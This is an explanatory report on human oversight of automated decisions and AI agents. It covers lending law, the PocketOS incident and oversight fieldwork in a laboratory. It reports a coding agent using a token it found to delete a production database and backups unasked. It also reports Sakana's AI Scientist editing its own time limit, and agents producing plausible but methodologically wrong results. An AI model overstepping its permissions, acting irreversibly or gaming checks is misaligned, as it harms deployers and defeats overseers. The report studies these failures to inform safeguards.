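Enforcement may be limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 a firm will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before facing action. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need less than half of one extra employee's time. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that individuals cannot sue under the law and that many likely users of the technology are exempt. Most hospitals, for instance, are exempt from the main duties except when they make employment decisions.

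### One lender under three sets of rules

A hypothetical online lender makes personal loans in Germany, California and Colorado. It buys credit scores from a vendor, and its system recommends refusing anyone who scores below 500. In a year, 2,000 applicants in each place fall below that score. A loan officer spends about two minutes on each file and must either confirm the refusal or approve the loan. The officers approve 40 of the 2,000, or 2%.

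In Germany, a refusal rate of 98% closely resembles the pattern in the SCHUFA case. The vendor's score is therefore probably an automated decision under the GDPR, even though a loan officer confirms every refusal. The vendor needs a legal exception and has to give applicants meaningful information about how it calculates the score. The lender could reply that its officers reach the same conclusion from other evidence. It could support this with the blind test suggested earlier for insurers, in which officers decide without seeing the score. If those officers approve many more applicants, the score is causing the refusals.

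From December 2027, the lender will also have to meet the AI Act's duties for credit scoring, unless the vendor's product is old enough to be exempt. It will have to appoint competent overseers with real authority, assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, and notify applicants. The Act will apply regardless of how often the officers disagree with the score.

Under California's automated decision rules, the question would be whether two minutes is enough to analyse the score and the other relevant information. The rules list lending as a significant decision, but they probably would not cover most of these refusals. They are part of the state's privacy law, which exempts many uses of credit reports and also exempts personal data that lenders handle under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That Act covers most data on personal loans. The California rules would still matter when the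 same lender used software to hire loan officers.

Under Colorado's law, the lender must give all 1,960 refused applicants an explanation, because the score clearly influences the decision. It can use the notice that federal credit law already requires, if it adds anything else Colorado requires. If 100 applicants request a review, someone must look at evidence such as payslips and bank statements, and be free to ignore the score, wherever a review is commercially reasonable. The lender cannot just give those applications another two-minute check.

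| | EU, under the GDPR | EU, under the AI Act | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover this score? | Probably, because the lender relies on it strongly | Yes, from December 2027, unless the product is exempt | Mostly not, because of exemptions for financial data | Yes, from January 2027 |
| Can human review take the decision outside the rules? | Yes, if the score no longer largely determines the result | No | Yes, if the review meets the definition | No |
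| When does a person have to review it? | When an applicant contests it, under the contract and consent exceptions | Oversight applies throughout use | Before the decision, if the firm wants to avoid the rules | After a refusal, on request and where commercially reasonable |

If a rule stops applying once a person is involved, the lender has a reason to appoint one. It can do this properly, by giving officers more time and evidence, or it can merely add a confirmation button and exaggerate the officers' role. An outsider reading the lender's written procedures would struggle to tell which it had done.

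### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by algorithms, some required that officials be free to override the algorithm, and others required meaningful human input. He argued that all of them assumed people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that policymakers had not tested this assumption.

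Green found that people often defer to bad recommendations, override good ones, and struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is. The hiring experiments described earlier are consistent with this. A ban on solely automated decisions is also easy to satisfy with a superficial human check.

He then argued that such policies can be worse than useless. An agency might hesitate to adopt an algorithm that it knows is unreliable or biased. If the law allows the algorithm as long as a person oversees it, the agency can go ahead, and the public has a false sense of security. When the algorithm causes harm, its vendor and the managers who chose it can blame the employee who approved the result.

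This could happen in a private firm such as the hypothetical lender. Its managers know that the score is sometimes wrong, but they justify using it because officers check every refusal. If the officers correct almost none of the errors, the lender has bought a flawed score because it relied on a safeguard that does not work.

Green proposed that an agency should have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for a decision, and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before relying on people to supervise it. The public would then review and approve this justification before the agency could proceed. Without evidence that the oversight works, the agency could not use it to excuse the algorithm's faults.

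He was writing about governments, and the public has no comparable say over which credit score a lender buys. But a regulator could ask a lender for the same evidence. It would fit well in the lender's Article 27 assessment, which already has to describe the lender's oversight.

### The case for keeping the requirement

Human checks sometimes have an effect. Employees at Foodstuffs North Island, for example, left nearly a third of alerts unconfirmed. Much of the evidence against oversight comes from people judging recommendations one at a time, but Article 26 also requires firms to monitor the system and suspend it when necessary. A validator who finds that a score fails for self-employed borrowers does not have to catch each mistake individually.

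A person can also consider facts the system never had. An applicant whose credit file contains somebody else's debt needs a reviewer who will look at proof and correct the decision. Such a review is worth having even if reviewers don't make the lender's predictions more accurate on average. A statistical test of oversight could miss this benefit unless it included appeals.

Requiring proof first also has drawbacks. A small employer may not have enough cases to test its reviewers, and some serious errors are rare. If one decision in 1,000 contains such an error, a firm would have to examine about 30,000 decisions to find 30 errors. If lawmakers dropped the oversight requirement while they waited for better evidence, some firms would save money by removing the reviewers and keeping the algorithm. The requirement at least gives a regulator grounds to ask who was in charge, what training they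 had, and whether they could overrule the system.

A law could follow Green's proposal and still require human reviewers, as long as it did not treat their presence as proof that a system is safe. The AI Act, California's regulations and Colorado's law do not go that far, because none requires a firm to measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes.

The lender could measure fairly cheaply how often its officers catch wrong scores. It could take 100 old applications from creditworthy people, introduce errors into the data so that they receive low scores, and mix the files into the officers' normal work with the correct documents attached. If the officers caught 12, their true success rate would probably be between 7% and 20%. The lender could then repeat the test, giving officers ten minutes per file and hiding the score until they had reached a view. If they still missed most of the errors,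 the lender would have to fix the score or stop using it to refuse people.

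## PocketOS: a coding agent deletes a company's database

An AI agent can act too fast for anyone to intervene. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small American software company, in about nine seconds. Car rental firms use PocketOS's software to manage bookings, payments, customer records and vehicles. The company's founder, Jer Crane, said nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

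The agent was Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. Railway, a cloud hosting company, stored the database. PocketOS was the deployer and depended on all three suppliers.

### From a login problem to a missing database

According to Crane, as reported in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software where developers try changes before customers see them. It ran into a problem with its login credentials and then found an API token in an unrelated file. An API lets one program send commands to another, and a token is a digital key that proves the sender has permission.

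The agent used the token to send Railway a single command to delete a volume (a storage area). This volume held the production database, the live one customers relied on. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume at once, without requiring confirmation. PocketOS's recent backups were in the same volume, so they were deleted too. ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, reports that Railway's documentation mentioned that backups were stored this way, but Crane had not known about it.

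The newest backup Crane could find at the time was three months old. Rental companies lost the bookings and customer sign-ups made since then, and some could not find records for people arriving to collect a car. PocketOS began reconstructing the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site. Railway's own account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on screen. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Railway at first indicated it could not recover the data. Once Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, was in touch with Crane, Railway restored everything within 30 minutes, according to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, ABC News, 2026).

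The newest records were missing for roughly two or three days. Leib dates the recovery to Sunday 26 April, while Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, dates it to the Monday. News reports generally say that the outage lasted about 30 hours, but Crane was already describing a 30-hour timeline on 25 April, before he had the data back. The restoration itself took half an hour, so most of the delay seems to have come from finding out that a copy existed and reaching somebody who could restore it.

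### What rests on the founder's word

Most of the story comes from Crane's posts on the social network X. Railway has confirmed some of it:

| Claim | Main source | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found a token on the user's machine and deleted a production volume with it | Crane | Railway confirmed this and published the command |
| Railway's API deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it | Crane | Railway confirmed this |
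| The deletion took nine seconds | Crane | Railway's account gives no time |
| The task was routine and nobody requested a deletion | Crane | Railway repeated this, but may have relied on Crane |
| PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules | Crane | The agent's later reply, which Crane published |
| Railway recovered the data | Railway | Crane confirmed this |

Both sides had interests to protect, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway used its account of the incident to promote safer ways for agents to use its service. But Railway conceded the points that embarrassed it most, so the sequence of technical events is fairly well established. It is less certain what PocketOS had told the agent to do and how it had set up Cursor. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it could find no public statement from Anysphere or Anthropic.

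In the OECD's incident database, the AI-generated summary for *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports "significant data loss" and leaves out the recovery, so firms that look up the incident there may think the data was never recovered.

### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself. It replied that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked. It also wrote, "I violated every principle I was given", and listed the rules it had broken. Several news outlets called this a confession.

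The reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted. A language model generates text that fits the conversation so far. When a user asks why it deleted a database, an apology that lists broken rules is a likely response whatever caused the deletion. Live Science adds that agents can be sycophantic, producing what seems likely to please the user. Even the reasoning a model writes out while it works may not faithfully explain its actions.

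Some of the reply can still be useful, because PocketOS could check it against other records. The agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation, and a log of the files and pages it opened would confirm or refute that. The session transcript would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion, but no log could confirm that the agent "guessed".

The right remedy depends on why the agent deleted the database. Clearer labels might have prevented the deletion if the agent mistook the live volume for a test one, but they would have made little difference if it had the right information and disregarded a rule. PocketOS could not tell from the agent's apology which had happened, so it needed a safeguard that would work in both cases.

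### What each company controlled

| Company | What it controlled | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model's training, which affects how it acts when a task gets stuck | Train the model more reliably to stop and ask before a destructive step |
| Anysphere | How Cursor carries out the model's commands and when it requires approval | Hold any command that deletes data until a person approves it |
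| Railway | What each token allows, how deletion works, and its off-site backups | Make narrow tokens the easy choice and delay every deletion |
| PocketOS | The keys on its machines, the agent's instructions and its own backups | Keep the token out of the agent's reach and store a backup elsewhere |

Crane considered Railway's failures "arguably worse than Cursor's" because they affected every customer with live data on the platform. Some people on social media blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it". That fairly describes what he intended, but the agent could use any key it could read. Somebody had created a token with access to the whole account and left it on a machine where an agent was working.

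Railway shares responsibility for that token. It already offered tokens with narrower access, but Abdelwahab concedes that the creation process did not make clear which to pick, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. PocketOS's share of the responsibility depends partly on whether it had let Cursor run commands without approval, which is unclear from the press coverage. Crane pointed out that Cursor stressed human approval for privileged operations in its advice.

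PocketOS could not have solved the problem just by buying a better model, since by Crane's account it was already using the best one on sale. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from July 2026, describes a case in which the newer Claude Opus 5 confused a live database with a test one and destroyed it. The developer had given the agent unrestricted rights, and backups saved only part of the data. We can't tell from two incidents how often each model makes this mistake, and the newer one may well make it less often. But a firm that can lose its whole database in one command needs protection against rare mistakes too.

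### Why a written rule was not a limit

Crane said PocketOS had put explicit safety rules in its project settings. An agent receives such rules as text, along with its task, the code and any error messages, and the model generates its next action from all of that text. A rule against destructive commands makes such a command less likely, but nothing outside the model enforces it. Models sometimes disregard instructions, and a deployer has to plan for this before technical alignment research has explained why it happens.

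Suppose an agent has a 99.9% chance of following a rule each time it could break it. Over 1,000 independent opportunities, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. At 99.99%, the chance of a violation is still about 10%. An agent that works all day for several developers could reach 1,000 opportunities quickly.

A permission works differently because another computer enforces it. If a token covers only the staging environment, Railway's server rejects a request to delete a production volume, even if a misunderstood instruction or a persuasive error message led the agent to send it. This protection can still fail if the server has a bug or someone sets it up wrongly.

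An earlier incident involved a similar gap between what an agent was told to do and what it had permission to do. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent evidently could still change the database during the freeze. Nolan (2025), reporting for Fortune, connects the incident to "vibe coding", in which people describe what they want in ordinary language and an agent writes the code. Someone who works this way may not know which commands are dangerous, so asking them to approve each one offers little protection.

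### Narrow permissions, delayed deletion and separate backups

A Railway account token gives access to everything in a customer's account, a workspace token gives access to one workspace, and a project token gives access to one project and can be limited to a single environment within it. The PocketOS token was an account token. If it had been a project token limited to staging, the agent's supposed guess that it could affect only staging would have been correct.

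Narrow tokens only help if the agent can't get hold of broader ones. Railway also offers a connection for AI tools that keeps no tokens on the user's disk. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the tool can reach. The tool then gets a short-lived token and a fixed set of functions. An agent can still apply a permitted function to the wrong thing, and an agent that can run other commands could still use an old token it finds in a file, so Abdelwahab's claim that this connection makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

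Delaying deletion gives customers time to recover data deleted by mistake. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the older API route that the agent used deleted them immediately. After the incident, Railway added the 48-hour delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. Cooper also promoted Guardrails, which lets a customer's administrators disable certain actions for other staff. When Railway described Guardrails that week, it had two available rules, both about public network access, and neither restricted deletion.

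The delay works only if somebody notices in time. PocketOS would have noticed at once because its customers could not work. But if an agent deleted a rarely used archive at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the 48 hours would run out on Sunday evening, before most staff returned. To catch such deletions, the firm could automatically message two people whenever anyone schedules one. It should also check that the agent's token cannot shorten the delay.

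Crane wanted destructive commands to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. One of his suggestions was typing the volume's name, which might stop a hurried person but probably not an agent, since the agent's command already contained the volume's identifier. Another was approval by text message, which is safer because the request reaches a person through a separate device, provided the agent cannot read that device's messages.

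A separate backup is the last resort, and it also protects against mistakes that delayed deletion does not cover, such as an agent overwriting every booking with the wrong date. It has to be stored in a different place and need a different key, or the same command could destroy both copies. Railway's disaster backups met both conditions, but Crane did not know he could count on them and could not restore them himself. A firm can test its own backup by restoring last night's copy to an empty test database and comparing the number of bookings.

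Other victims were less fortunate. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season, leaving the show unable to air. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, more than 400 files a second, a developer watching the screen who took ten seconds to react would have lost over 4,000 files.

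### Singapore's framework for AI agents

Singapore has published some of the most detailed official advice on these controls. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for any organisation that deploys agents, including those it buys. The government launched the first version on 22 January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, after comments from more than 60 companies, and IMDA updated it on 5 June. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, the framework is voluntary, but firms remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

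The first of the framework's four parts is to assess and limit the risks before deployment. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, which is its freedom to decide how to pursue a goal. An agent that plans freely but can only read files may be less dangerous than one that follows a fixed procedure and can delete them. The firm also considers how sensitive the data is, whether the agent can access external systems, whether its actions are reversible and how well it can see into a supplier's product.

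IMDA recommends giving each agent only the tools and data it needs for its task. Each agent should also have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and should generally have no more authority than the person who delegates to it. That limit on authority would not have been enough at PocketOS, because if a developer is allowed to delete the production database, an agent with the same authority can too.

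Dayos, a software company in the framework's case studies, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad an error would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, status questions | Complete the request with the user's confirmation; a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks |
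| 30% | Correcting links between systems, diagnosing failed connections | Investigate and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Changes to production, security or permissions | Nothing |

Under the Dayos rules, the PocketOS agent could have diagnosed its login problem and written up a proposed fix, but deleting a production volume would have fallen in the last group.

The second part of the framework makes people accountable. Leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams set basic protections, and users report problems. The firm should settle security and performance obligations in its contracts with outside companies, and should reduce what the agent does if a supplier cannot provide features such as limited keys and access logs. PocketOS could have asked Railway whether a token could delete live data and where the backups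 were, but only if it had realized that it needed to check these details.

IMDA also wants a person to approve high-stakes or irreversible actions and any action outside an agent's usual pattern. The approval request should be short and state the risk plainly. A firm can track override rates and response times to check whether approvers are actually reviewing requests, much as an insurer could for its reviewers. If the approver can't be reached, the system should block the action.

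Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, follows a version of this. It can read files without asking, but needs approval to edit them, run commands or contact other computers. Approval to edit lasts for one session, while approval to run a particular command can be permanent for a project. The PocketOS case illustrates a risk of permanent approval. The deletion command Railway published used curl, a common program for sending requests over the internet. A developer might permanently approve curl so that an agent can fetch documentation, but the agent could then also use it to send a deletion request. CodeBuddy can require fresh approval if a command looks suspicious, but the hosting company is better placed to block the request because its server identifies it as a deletion.

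The third part covers technical controls. For higher-risk actions, IMDA prefers fixed restrictions in the system to instructions in a prompt, because an agent may bypass or "forget" instructions. Firms should test whether an agent follows its procedures and uses the right tools with the right permissions, release it gradually, and keep logs that nobody can delete. They should also try forbidden actions to confirm that the restrictions work. For example, PocketOS could have created an empty volume in its live environment and tried to delete it with each key on the developer's machine.

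Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses a particularly strict version for the agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that lists which employee records the agent may use and sets a maximum total payment. Special hardware checks every action against that authorisation and blocks anything outside it, so the limits the director sets are also the agent's technical limits.

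The fourth part concerns users. People who deal with a company's agent should know that it is an agent, what it can do and whom to contact if it goes wrong. Employees who work with agents need training in how agents typically fail, and enough practice to do the essential work without them. Staff at the rental businesses that used PocketOS needed that ability when they had to serve people whose bookings had disappeared.

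The framework's advice fits the PocketOS incident well, but there is little evidence yet of how much difference it makes. The case studies mostly describe the companies' controls and include few results. Dayos reports that its agent took 45 days to replace an older system and saves $121,000 a year in licences, but gives no error rate for the requests the agent completes without an engineer. A firm could also follow the advice on paper and still miss a forgotten token if its risk assessment listed only the access it meant to give the agent.

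### Decision rights for a similar agent

Consider a hypothetical booking-software company with 12 employees, four of them developers. It uses a coding agent much as PocketOS did, and its hosting company holds deleted data for 48 hours. The head of engineering could assign decision rights like this:

| Action | Who authorises it | Who is told | Who can stop it | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
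| Read code and invented test data | Head of engineering, once, for all tasks | Nobody at the time; the system keeps a log | The developer who set the task | Nothing to reverse |
| Read real customer data | Head of engineering, for one task and a fixed period | The person responsible for privacy | Head of engineering or on-call engineer, by cancelling the key | No, if the data leaks |
| Edit test code | The developer who set the task | The other developers, through the change history | Any developer | Yes, by restoring the earlier version |
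| Change production | A second developer, who reviews the exact change | The on-call engineer and customer support | The on-call engineer | Usually, but not payments or emails already sent |
| Delete production data | Head of engineering and a second person; a person then carries it out | The founder, the on-call engineer and any affected customers | Either approver or the on-call engineer, during the 48 hours | For 48 hours, then only from a separate backup |

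Reading has two rows because it is riskier than it looks. The PocketOS agent could delete the database only after reading a file that contained a token. The company therefore keeps production keys off any machine where the agent works and fills the test database with invented customers. If a bug appears only with real records, a developer can ask for temporary access through a key that expires.

Each row needs a matching permission, or it is only a written rule. The agent gets a key that can read and edit the staging environment. It can propose a change to production, but the system releases the change only after the second developer approves it. None of the agent's keys can delete production data, so even a developer who wants to skip the procedure cannot use the agent to delete it.

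Nobody can interrupt a nine-second deletion after it starts, so the company has to either withhold permission in advance or add a delay that gives the people with authority to stop it time to act. The on-call engineer can release a production change to 5% of customers first and watch for errors. For a deletion, the hosting company messages both approvers and the on-call engineer when the 48-hour delay begins.

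If the PocketOS events happened at this company, the agent would hit the same login problem in staging and might find only its own key. If it tried to delete the production volume anyway, the hosting company would refuse and record the attempt. The developer would see a failed task and a warning, and spend a few minutes correcting the login details. If an old account token remained in a forgotten file, the hosting company would accept the deletion request, but the on-call engineer would get the message and cancel it.

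The table also has to cover absences. If the head of engineering is on a flight, deletions wait. Repairs are more urgent, so during an outage the on-call engineer may act alone to restore the previous version of the software and explain the decision to the others afterwards. That exception does not apply to deleting data, because that is rarely the only way to get a service running again.

### The cost in speed

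People use coding agents because they are fast, and approvals slow them down. Suppose the hypothetical company's agent takes 400 actions a day: 300 reads of code and test data, 90 edits to test code, 9 changes to production and 1 deletion request. If a person spent two minutes approving each action, the approvals would take more than 13 hours. Constant requests are tiring, so the developers would soon approve them without looking.

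Under the rules in the table, reads and test edits need no approval at the time. If a second developer spends 10 minutes on each of the nine production changes and two people spend 15 minutes each on the deletion, approval takes two hours in total. Developers on many software teams already review each other's production changes, so the added time may be smaller. The company could reduce it further by grouping the nine changes into two or three batches. Railway offers a feature that collects changes for review and applies them only after the customer approves.

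GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, used similar methods when it introduced coding agents in October 2025. It started with its own employees and lower-risk systems, and did not let the agents connect to outside tools. It later let users run agents in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where a mistake cannot spread, to reduce the burden on approvers. IMDA reports that agents in the sandbox can run some commands without constantly asking for approval. It is reasonable to leave them alone for longer because the sandbox limits the damage they can do.

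The other safeguards take little time once they are in place. A 48-hour delay on deletion rarely slows anyone down, because few people need data deleted immediately, although the company may pay for two more days of storage. Narrow keys take longer to set up and will sometimes block legitimate work. A developer who needs wider access at short notice will be tempted to create an account-wide token and leave it active, so the company should make temporary access quick to obtain.

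Supervising an agent may take some firms as much time as the agent saves. In a Rubrik survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, around 86% said that agents needed more manual oversight than they saved in efficiency, according to ACS. Rubrik sells security products, and its survey collected opinions rather than measuring hours. A company can measure the hours itself by recording for a month how long staff spend on approvals and repairs, and comparing this with how long similar tasks took before it had the agent.

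Crane still uses AI every day and told ABC News that he would be "stupid not to". He also said he had thought PocketOS was protected. A company in his position could spend an afternoon finding every key on its developers' machines and restoring one backup, which would probably cost it less than losing its bookings for a morning.

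## Supervising AI agents at work: fieldwork in a biology laboratory

PocketOS's customers could tell at once that its database was gone. An agent can also do harm that nobody notices, by producing tidy results with a bad method. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes examples from a computational biology laboratory, which Passi and Singh observed for the research institute Data & Society. The laboratory's biologists and computer scientists were testing how well agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, handle ordinary research tasks.

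Oversight is easier in this laboratory than in a company because the staff set the tasks themselves, know what a good answer looks like, and have time to examine the agent's work, and because a failed run harms nobody. A company that gives an agent real work usually has no known correct answer to compare the result with, and the employee who checks it has other work. If an error can fool specialists in the laboratory, a busy employee is likely to miss it too. But Passi and Singh describe a handful of incidents and don't report how often the agents failed, so the study is better evidence of how oversight goes wrong than of how often it does.

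### Between the goal and the result

A user gives an agent a goal, such as comparing two sets of measurements. The agent's language model turns the goal into a plan, which the agent carries out using other software. Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent did. Because the agent chooses many of the steps, the user delegates some judgment as well as labour.

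Things can go wrong when the model plans or when the agent acts. In 2024 the company Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, a system meant to carry out whole research projects. When experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to extend the limit by editing the code instead of making the experiments faster.

Passi and Singh set four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must know enough about what the system can and cannot do, see enough of its actions, have meaningful control over its behaviour, and be able to intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is no use to someone who can't tell that the agent has gone wrong. In the products Passi and Singh examined, the builders had mostly provided some control and ways to intervene, such as confirmation prompts, which are easier to build than a clear account of what the agent has done.

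### Two errors that left the results looking right

One of the laboratory's tasks used videos of fruit flies walking while a light switched on and off. Tracking software had estimated each fly's speed in every frame, and the agent had to compare the speeds with the light on and off. The laboratory's rule is to average each fly's speeds first, then average across flies. The agent produced a neat file, and its figures fell within the margin the team had set for a correct answer.

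When the team reviewed the agent's steps, they found that it had used one fly with plenty of data to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Suppose four flies speed up by 1, 2, 3 and 6 millimetres per second when the light comes on. The average is 3, so an agent would get the right answer if it used only the third fly, but double the right answer if it used only the fourth. Either way, the result would hide how much the flies differ, which a biologist needs to know to judge whether the light has a reliable effect.

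A company could have the same problem. An agent asked for the average delivery time across 40 warehouses might use the time from one typical warehouse for all of them, and the manager would have no reason to doubt the figure. But the method doesn't always matter this much. If an agent renames 500 files correctly, few employers will care how it did so.

Ryo, the project's lead researcher, described another error, which can arise when an agent labels a fly's leg as standing on the ground or swinging through the air. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. If an agent moves data between them without correcting for this, every label ends up one frame off. The code runs without an error message, and the graph still looks plausible. If each step takes five frames of swinging and five of standing, the shift mislabels two frames in every ten,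 but the fly still appears to spend half its time swinging, so checking only that total would not reveal the error.

### Reviewing, monitoring and steering

The team discovered the substitute fly by reviewing the agent's work afterwards. This kind of review depends on records that a person can follow. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. The agents had to find which two cities where American presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. They exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take a reviewer half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. The agent's own explanation would be shorter, but it may be incomplete or wrong. Review afterwards also comes too late to prevent irreversible actions.

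Monitoring an agent while it works can catch a mistake before later steps build on it. The laboratory's team doesn't watch its agents continuously, but Ryo has a quick way to check whether an analysis still makes sense. When a fly walks, its left and right legs alternate, so the two lines on a graph of their positions should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something has gone wrong. Passi and Singh recommend selective cues like this one over a scrolling log of everything the agent does, which nobody can interpret as fast as it appears. But a cue shows only what somebody designed it to show, and these two lines would still alternate if every label were one frame out.

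People can also steer an agent before it starts, by restricting its permissions, as in the PocketOS case, or by telling it how to do the task. The laboratory's team debated how much to tell the agent. Their minimal instructions gave it the goal, the data and the desired output. Their maximal ones added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that the fuller version could "smuggle a solution" into the test, so that the agent would get credit for the scientists' thinking. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal instructions. To Ryo's surprise, the maximal ones made it process more text, which made the run more expensive.

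A company faces a similar trade-off, although it wants the work done and has no reason to worry about that sort of cheating. An employee who spells out every step has already done much of the job, but the agent has to guess at any step the employee leaves out. Detailed instructions are probably worth writing for a report the agent produces every week. For a single task, checking the result may take less time.

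### The argument that agents wear down their overseers

All three methods need an overseer who is alert and knows the subject. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that working with agents damages both alertness and knowledge. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Passi also co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy*, so the two works are not independent.

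They argue that an agent produces more material than a person can review and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. Users develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users also lose skill, because the agent now does the underlying work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation: the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is for the unusual situations in which they must take over.

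Mitchell and colleagues add that developers could make the problem worse by training agents on users' approvals. A tired user may accept a confident summary without reading further, and the training would then favour confident summaries. They present this as a risk and don't report any measurements of it.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. That difference is real, but it shows only that people have more to learn, not that they can't adapt. To settle the matter, researchers would have to measure how attention and skill change over time.

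### What approval figures can show

Claude Code asks for permission by default before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests. As with the override rates of insurers' staff, this could mean that users are careless or that nearly all the requests are harmless. We would need to know how many of the accepted requests users should have refused to tell which, and that figure is missing.

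*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval, in many cases to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request contained too little information for them to make a decision. A few reports involved both problems. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the file could contain any instructions. Paying closer attention would not have helped much in such cases, because the relevant information was not on the screen.

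*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may repeatedly approve an agent's requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, rather than trust. An employer therefore shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as evidence that an agent can be trusted with more freedom. It also can't assume that a developer who reads an agent's code carefully will be as careful about its actions, such as deleting a file, which may leave no trace in the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers know little about whether care in one task carries over to the other.

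### Skill loss: the evidence from colonoscopy

The best-known measurements of skill loss come from medicine and do not involve agents. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 and used it on some days but not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

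The study was observational, and more than the software changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier doctors may have been tired or short of time. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything that differed.

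On days when the doctors had the software, detection was also lower than before it arrived. They found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4%, although that gap could be due to chance. Either their own searching had weakened so much that the software did not make up for it, or something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, had reduced detection both with and without the software.

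In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in an examination, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

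| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, while using AI on other days |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI was gone |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI was gone |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss of skill in either Norwegian group, but this does not prove that none occurred. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%, close in size to the Polish fall. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, and by then they had also gained a year or more of ordinary practice, which could have masked a loss.

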